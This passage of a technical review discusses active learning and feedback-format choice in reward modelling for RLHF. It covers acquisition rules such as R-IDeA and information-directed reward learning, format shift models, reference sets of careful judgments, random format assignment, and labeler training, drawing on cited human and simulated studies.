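$D$ measures how far the questions asked so far, $h$, are from the test questions. The middle factor favors a question that makes the training set more representative, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters. The last factor favors questions on which the learner disagrees with a second model, $g$, by more than a threshold $\tau$, and $\kappa$ controls how sharply the score rises around that threshold. The program trains $g$ to fit the same answers while disagreeing with $\hat f$. This second model stands in for $\bar f$, which is unavailable to the learner.

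The rule aims to request labels where the two errors currently reinforce each other, so that the new labels can correct the learner there. However, it uses only the size of the disagreement, and the direction also matters. A large gap between $\hat f$ and $\bar f$ does not guarantee that the errors reinforce each other, although Tang and colleagues argue that a large enough one does. If the truth is 1, the best prediction is 0.7 and the learner predicts 2, the gap is large but the errors have opposite signs.

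The rule, R-IDeA, was tested on fitting a straight line to a curve, locating two hidden sound sources, and choosing when to take blood samples after giving a drug. When the learner's model was wrong, R-IDeA had the lowest error in all three tasks, ahead of random selection, information gain, and a version without the last factor. In the sound and drug tasks, its questions were also the least representative of the test set, so representativeness can't explain its advantage there. In the curve task, when the learner's model was right, all the methods ended up about equally accurate.

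The cause of the gains is less certain than the gains themselves. The paper notes that the last term of the error is always zero in linear regression, so R-IDeA's advantage in that task must have another source, presumably lower estimation bias. The gains also depend on the settings. Both new rules did worse than random selection when $\lambda$ was low and the model was badly wrong. A developer who doesn't know the truth would find it hard to choose $\lambda$ and $\tau$ well.

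### From choosing inputs to choosing formats

Sloman and colleagues, like Tang and colleagues, tested programs that chose inputs rather than switched feedback formats. Both groups assumed that the distribution of answers to a given input stays the same whichever inputs the program selects. But the evidence from psychology suggests that a new format can change the answers themselves.

One way to apply their results is to treat the format as part of the input. "Compare A and B" and "rate A" then count as different inputs, each with its own distribution of answers. This works only if those distributions stay the same throughout the project. If labelers tire, or if an earlier comparison affects a later rating, the answer to "rate A" depends on what the controller asked before.

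The learner's model must also link the feedback formats correctly. It can use the same reward function for all of them, or it can include a separate shift for each format. If the shifts exist and the model omits them, it has the kind of misspecification that makes targeted questions risky.

The developer would also have to define the test questions, including their formats. If 80% of them are comparisons, R-IDeA's middle factor pushes the controller toward asking for about 80% comparisons, whether or not that mix captures what labelers intend.

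Under these assumptions, a controller that always picks the format with the highest information gain could learn less accurately than one that picks formats at random. That would be a stronger objection than the earlier finding that random choice is hard to beat, because random choice would be better even with plenty of labels. But this is only a prediction until someone tests it on real labelers.

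### When the quicker format is more faithful

The easier format can also be the more accurate one. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave seven tasks to 100 people each. At random, people either compared pairs of items or gave a number for each item. To score the numbers in the same way, the researchers converted them into comparisons. Five of the tasks had known correct answers:

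| Task | Errors, comparisons | Errors, numbers | Median time, comparisons | Median time, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |

The comparisons were more accurate in every task. If people compared items by scoring each one in their heads and picking the higher score, asking for the scores should have worked at least as well.

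The difference in speed is smaller than it looks in the table, because each comparison covered two items and people therefore made half as many comparisons as estimates. Comparing two distances took about 10 seconds and estimating one took about 19, but for piano notes each answer took about 13 seconds in both formats.

A number contains more information than a comparison, so the researchers also combined the answers of five people at a time and estimated the actual quantities. For distances, using comparisons instead of numbers cut the squared error from 0.330 to 0.168. For spelling, numbers did slightly better (0.350 against 0.358), but the difference was far smaller than the variation between runs. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise in each format on a few items with known answers before choosing one. This is harder for reward models, where many questions have no agreed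 answer.

A format can also avoid a bias altogether. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, optimism distorted demonstrations because the person had to predict where each move would lead. Someone comparing two finished paths doesn't have to predict anything, so this kind of optimism can't affect the choice.

But comparisons aren't always easier. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots, participants who had to compare every pair of settings became severely tired and completed only about 41 comparisons in the 30 minutes allowed. Describing what they wanted in their own words was less burdensome. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference in time between comparing captions and rating them, because reading took up much of the time. Its eight participants did find comparisons more natural and less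 ambiguous.

Mental effort may also make a response model less accurate. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught people a rule for judging behavior. In one condition, the training didn't shift people's preferences toward the rule, and the researchers suspect that learning a difficult rule and then a new task had tired the participants. A format that demands less effort might therefore produce answers closer to what the learner assumes, which would improve both speed and fidelity.

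Some intermediate formats seem to offer this combination. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) had people rate machine translations one at a time or several together. Rating two side by side took less time per translation than rating one alone, and rating three together gave the lowest disagreement and the most stable results. Rating translations together keeps an absolute scale while giving people something to compare with.

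More labels per hour don't always mean more learning. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, experts produced 86.7% more preferences when comparing groups of behaviors than when comparing pairs, and made slightly fewer mistakes. But when simulated labelers gave the same number of preferences in both formats, groups chosen by the program led to worse policies than pairs did. The policies improved when the simulated labelers chose a varied set of groups themselves.

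*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) asked people to compare two long responses and mark the passages they liked or disliked. This took 455 seconds, 9% longer than a plain comparison, and produced about ten training pairs instead of one. But a language model created most of those pairs by rewriting the disliked passages, so the method is faithful only if the rewrites fix what the person objected to.

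A controller can fail to recognize a format that is both quicker and more faithful. Suppose the noise levels in the opening example are swapped, so that comparisons have an error of $1/n$ and ratings $0.09 + 4/n$. Comparisons are then better at every budget. But if the controller measures error on held-out ratings, comparisons appear to have an error of $0.09 + 1/n$ and ratings $4/n$. With 34 or more labels, the controller would choose ratings, even though they are noisier and biased.

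## Ways to keep the choice of format tied to intent

A developer who worries that a controller favors the wrong format can change the controller's target, model each format's effect, check every format against independent judgments, assign some formats at random, or train the labelers. In studies with people, researchers have tested labeler training and models shared across several formats. They have tested new targets only with simulated answers. Researchers have so far only proposed independent judgments and random assignment as safeguards for format controllers.

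### Aiming for the differences that matter

The generalized acquisition function is the formula by which Ellis and colleagues favor questions that should bring the learner's candidate reward functions into agreement. The designer defines agreement with an alignment metric $f(w, w')$, which is high when the reward functions $w$ and $w'$ are equivalent for the purpose at hand. The score of a question $Q$ is

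$$\sum_{q} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[P(q \mid Q, w)\,P(q \mid Q, w')\,f(w,w')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w''}\big[P(q \mid Q, w'')\big]},$$

where $q$ runs over the possible answers, and $w$, $w'$ and $w''$ are independent draws from the learner's current belief.

Suppose egg answers A and B are both known to be better than C and D, but the order within each pair is unknown. The four possible rankings are equally likely, and the labeler never makes a mistake. Comparing A with B yields one bit of information, and so does comparing C with D. If the developer only needs to find the best answer, $f$ can be 1 when two reward functions agree on which answer is best and 0 otherwise. Comparing C with D then scores 0.5, no better than asking nothing, while comparing A with B scores 1.

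Information gain is the special case in which $f$ is the logarithm of the probability the learner gives to $w$ after the answer. Ellis and colleagues tried three other metrics. The first measures whether two reward functions predict the same answers to a set of questions, and the second measures whether they rank a set of behaviors similarly. The third, EPIC distance, ignores differences that never change the best policy.

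The designer can compute the first two metrics on material from the setting where the system will work, even if the questions come from elsewhere. In one test, the learner asked about comments from a veterinary forum, then judged writing quality in a philosophy forum. It did better with the new targets than with information gain. However, the 50 labelers were simulated, each by a randomly generated reward function over features such as readability and sentiment. The version that targeted predicted answers also beat the version that targeted rankings on the ranking metric, so targeting the metric that best describes the purpose doesn't guarantee the best result on that metric.

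Ellis and colleagues were extending an idea that Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, had applied to the choice of policy. Their learner samples reward functions from its belief and trains a candidate policy for each. It then picks the two candidates whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, and asks the question that should reveal most about this difference:

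$$\pi_1, \pi_2 = \arg\max_{\pi,\pi'} H\big(\hat G(\pi) - \hat G(\pi') \mid \mathcal{D}\big), \qquad q^* = \arg\max_{q} I\big(\hat G(\pi_1) - \hat G(\pi_2);\, (q, \hat y) \mid \mathcal{D}\big).$$

Here $\hat G(\pi)$ is the learner's belief about the total reward of policy $\pi$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of answers so far, $\hat y$ is the predicted answer to question $q$, and $I$ is information gain.

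In the paper's example, a robot collects food for someone but can make only four moves. Both routes that might be best include the cherry and miss the pear, so the robot needs ratings of only the apple and the corn, which takes two questions instead of four. The robot can use the same calculation to choose a format. Suppose one route collects the apple and the other the corn, and the robot's uncertainty about each food is independent, with variance 1. The difference in value between the routes then has variance 2. An exact rating of the apple lowers that variance to 1, while an exact answer to "how much better is the apple than the corn?" lowers it to 0.

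The gains in simulation were sometimes large. In one task, a swimming robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 ratings, the method's policy scored 2.4 points below the best, compared with 11.8 for random questions and 13.3 for ordinary information gain. The learned reward was accurate where accuracy mattered for the policy, though not necessarily more accurate overall. Across eight standard control tasks, the method learned faster on average but did worse than random questions in a few.

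Lindner and colleagues tested ratings and comparisons in separate experiments, so their results don't show how well the method would choose between them. The method also took about 40 hours of computing on the corridor task, compared with two or three for the simpler methods. For a language model, the candidate policies would be several separately trained models.

Both methods rely on the response model. If two policies differ mainly in how polished their answers look, and ratings give polish too much weight, ratings will separate the policies quickly and the controller will favor ratings. Calibrating the rationality coefficient or using R-IDeA can reduce some of the damage from a wrong response model, but neither identifies what people value differently across formats.

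### Separating a shared value from the format's effect

A learner can allow for such differences by giving each format its own shift. In a simple version, the average judgment of item $i$ in format $f$ is

$$m_{if} = v_i + s_f,$$

where $v_i$ is the value that all formats share and $s_f$ is the shift that format $f$ adds.

To put comparisons and ratings in the same terms, let each item be a pair of answers, one fuller and one shorter, and let $v_i$ be how much better the fuller one is. The shift is then the extra credit that a format gives to fullness. Suppose labelers judge one pair about boiling eggs and another about cooking rice, with enough labels to remove the noise:

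| Pair | Gap in comparisons | Gap in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Rice | 0.3 | −0.2 |

If labelers only compare the egg answers and only rate the rice answers, the learner has two numbers, 1.0 and −0.2. These aren't enough to determine whether the fuller rice answer is really worse or whether ratings undervalue fullness. Once labelers judge the egg pair in both formats, the learner can estimate that fullness counts for 0.5 less in ratings than in comparisons. Having them judge the rice pair in both formats then tests whether the shift is the same for both pairs.

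Even with all four numbers, the learner doesn't know which format is right. Adding any constant $c$ to both values and subtracting it from both shifts changes none of the predictions:

$$(v_i + c) + (s_f - c) = v_i + s_f.$$

The fuller rice answer is better by 0.3 if comparisons have no shift, but worse by 0.2 if ratings have no shift. More labels make the four numbers more precise but don't help show which assumption is right.

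The example also assumes that both formats use the same scale. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) describes a program that switches between ratings and comparisons to find the best items in a pool. It assumes that each item has the same underlying value in both formats but lets the formats differ in reliability. Doubling every value and halving both reliabilities would leave the predicted answers unchanged, so yes-or-no answers alone can't determine the scale. The paper cites evidence that this kind of model fits human data well, which suggests that in some tasks the formats differ mainly in noise.

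Image quality is one area where researchers have linked formats using human data. Mikhailiuk, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality*, combined four datasets of distorted images, some with ratings and one with comparisons. They assumed that

$$r_i = a\,\pi_i + b,$$

where $\pi_i$ is the average rating of image $i$ and $r_i$ is its quality on the comparison scale. To estimate the links, they collected 6,000 new comparisons from 20 people. The combined scores had a correlation of 0.71 with held-out comparisons between datasets. A neural network that tried to infer the links without the new comparisons reached only 0.27. This is good evidence that a learner needs linking questions.

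However, $b$ raises or lowers every image in a dataset equally, so it can't reverse an order the way a shift toward fullness can. Image researchers also have an undistorted original as a fixed point, and most questions to a chatbot have no equivalent. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025) uses the same linear link for compressed video.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* handles disagreement between formats by using each for a different purpose. Fifteen experts compared and rated 150 Chinese paintings. The comparisons determined the order, and the ratings on which experts agreed most closely anchored the scale. Two statistical methods for combining the formats gave the same result for 98.5% of pairs. But both methods used the same comparisons and anchor ratings, so any bias in that data would affect both.

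Psychologists face a similar problem when parents and teachers rate the same child. Geiser, Burns and Servera (2014), in *Testing for measurement invariance and latent mean differences across methods*, point out that correlations show whether raters rank children in the same order, but not whether one group of raters consistently gives higher scores. They recommend comparing the averages too, after checking that the questionnaire works the same way for each group.

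Many models in this field treat one method as the reference and describe the others as deviations from it. According to *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models*, researchers typically pick the reference from a theory about which method is most valid. The choice matters because the estimated trait includes whatever is peculiar to the reference, as *Level-specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state-trait theory* explains. Similarly, a developer who sets the shift for comparisons to zero builds the bias of comparisons into the "shared" value.

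### A reference set of considered judgments

To decide between formats, a developer needs evidence that is independent of both. One proposal is a reference set of careful judgments on questions drawn at random from real use. Labelers would check the facts, read each answer alone and then beside the alternative, and be able to revise their verdict the next day. The controller would not influence which questions enter the set, and no reward model would train on it.

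The developer would then score every format on the same reference set. In the earlier example with 100 pairs, comparisons and ratings each won by 30 points when tested on their own labels. With a reference set, the considered verdicts on the 30 disputed pairs would decide which format scores higher.

If each judgment takes 20 minutes, 500 judgments take about 167 hours. Suppose exactly one of two reward models is right on 30% of these pairs. The standard error of the difference in their accuracy is then $\sqrt{0.3/500}$, or about 2.4 percentage points, so the developer could detect a large advantage for one format but not a small one.

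The reference set would be far too small to score each batch of labels. In the earlier calculation, detecting a 0.3-point gain took about 22,000 held-out comparisons, which would require more than 7,000 hours of slow judgments. A practical compromise is to steer the controller with quick labels and use the reference set only at a few checkpoints, to decide which formats the controller may keep using. Using the set rarely also makes the controller less likely to overfit to it.

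Careful procedures can still leave bias. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared outputs of different quality levels and picked the better one more often than chance. The researchers then regenerated the worse output in 300 pairs to reverse which output was longer, and asked returning participants to judge again. They estimate that about 66% of people's original advantage over chance was associated with length. A reference set therefore needs its own checks, such as pairs matched for length.

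Someone also has to decide what counts as a considered judgment. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for labelers. If labelers extend the designers' own judgments, the designers can overrule a verdict that misapplies the guidelines. If they provide evidence, their record of accuracy matters most. If they have authority, the designers can't discard a verdict merely because it looks badly reasoned.

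Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the most suitable role for the labelers' judgments in each. For the egg answers, those judgments could serve as evidence about the cooking time, while the labelers or users might have authority over how much detail is welcome. This choice affects the results, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent labelers alone changed many majority verdicts.

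The developer must also decide what to tell labelers about the system. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose that people's preferences depend partly on what they believe the system can do. For example, someone might approve of a robot's shortcut along a ledge only if they think the robot is steady enough. A labeler who reflects slowly but has a false belief about the system could reach a confident but mistaken verdict.

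### Assigning some formats at random

A controller's records can make a format look biased when it isn't. Suppose a project has equal numbers of cooking and medical questions, each with a fuller and a shorter answer. Labelers prefer the fuller answer in 40% of the cooking pairs and 80% of the medical pairs, whatever the format. The controller uses comparisons for 90% of the cooking pairs and 10% of the medical pairs, and ratings for the rest. The fuller answer then wins 44% of the time in comparisons and 76% in ratings. The gap comes entirely from how the controller assigned questions to formats.

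To correct this, the controller can choose formats partly at random and record the probability of each choice. An analyst can then weight each piece of feedback by the inverse of that probability, as in importance-weighted accuracy. A cooking comparison gets a weight of $1/0.9$ and a medical one a weight of $1/0.1$. After weighting, the fuller answer wins 60% of the time in both formats.

The weights can't correct for a format that the controller never uses on some kind of question, so a controller like INQUIRE would need to choose the format at random for a share of its questions. Very small probabilities are also a problem, because a few heavily weighted answers could dominate the result. At the 1.7% minimum in the earlier Exp3.S example, a single answer could get a weight of 60.

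With 1,000 randomly assigned answers in each of two formats and a preference rate of around 60%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points. If the controller assigns formats at random for 10% of its questions, the project needs 20,000 answers in total to reach that precision. This may slow learning only slightly, given how well random choice performed for Graves and colleagues.

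Random assignment can also provide the linking questions for a shared-value model, if some pairs go to different labelers in different formats. Comparing their answers measures the average effect of the format, but not whether a particular person's answer would change with it. Asking the same person in both formats could show that, though the first question might influence the second answer. Randomizing the order would help measure this influence. If a format also affects how labelers answer later questions, the developer should assign formats by session instead of by question.

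Experimenters already assign formats to people at random, as Shah and colleagues did in their study of comparisons and numbers. Random assignment inside a working format controller is untested. Even a precise estimate of the format's effect wouldn't show which format is closer to what labelers intend.

### Training labelers and rewording the question

A developer can also try to get people to answer the way the learner assumes they will. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested this with a driving game. The vehicle loses a point for each move on an ordinary road, gains a point for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. All participants learned these rules before comparing short clips of driving.

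The learner could interpret people's answers using the partial return model, in which people prefer the clip that earns more points, or the regret model, in which they prefer the clip whose decisions are closer to the best possible ones. If the vehicle in one clip collects coins while driving away from its destination, and the vehicle in another heads straight for the destination but doesn't arrive, the partial return model can favor the first clip and the regret model can favor the second.

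The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group that they tried to move toward one of the models. The table shows whether the answers fitted the intended model significantly better than the control group's answers did:

| Intervention | People per group | Toward partial return | Toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each clip's score under the model | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
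| Training people to use the model | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then judging a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No |

Showing the scores requires the true reward, so it only demonstrates that people can be influenced. Rewording the question is much easier to use. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Both new wordings also helped the learner find near-optimal driving more often, if it assumed the preference model that matched the wording.

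But wording can have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it earned. It did not have the intended effect to a significant degree, but it significantly shifted answers toward the regret model.

The evidence from training is weaker than the significance tests suggest. The tests compared individual answers, although each person gave about 50. In the training experiment, the researchers also excluded people who misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention. They excluded 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in more than their training.

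The paper's interventions are meant to change how people express their reward function, not the function itself. The experiments can't fully test whether they do, because every participant was given the same point values. With a fixed goal, training people can clarify their answers, and training them on regret did help the learner drive better. But a labeler judging a chatbot has no given point values, so asking which reply has better immediate outcomes might lead them to ignore a benefit they care about, such as helping the user learn.

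These preference models also differ little in most language-model training, which treats a whole response as a single step, so the lesson for feedback formats rests on analogy. A developer might tell labelers to judge each answer as if it were the only one the user will see, so that ratings and comparisons give similar weight to omissions. That would make the formats agree more, but the developer would then be deciding how to weigh omissions, and labelers may have their own views on that.

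The paper suggests that developers collect answers to different questions, rather than push everyone toward one model, because the answers can reveal different things. For example, answers based on partial return show that winning a lottery is better than losing, while answers based on regret show that buying the ticket was a bad decision.

A developer who trains labelers could test whether the training changed their values. The developer would train a random half of the labelers, build one policy from each group's answers, and have both groups judge the two policies without special instructions. If the untrained labelers also prefer the policy built from the trained labelers' answers, the training probably helped people express what they already wanted. If only the trained labelers prefer it, the training may have replaced their intent with the developer's.
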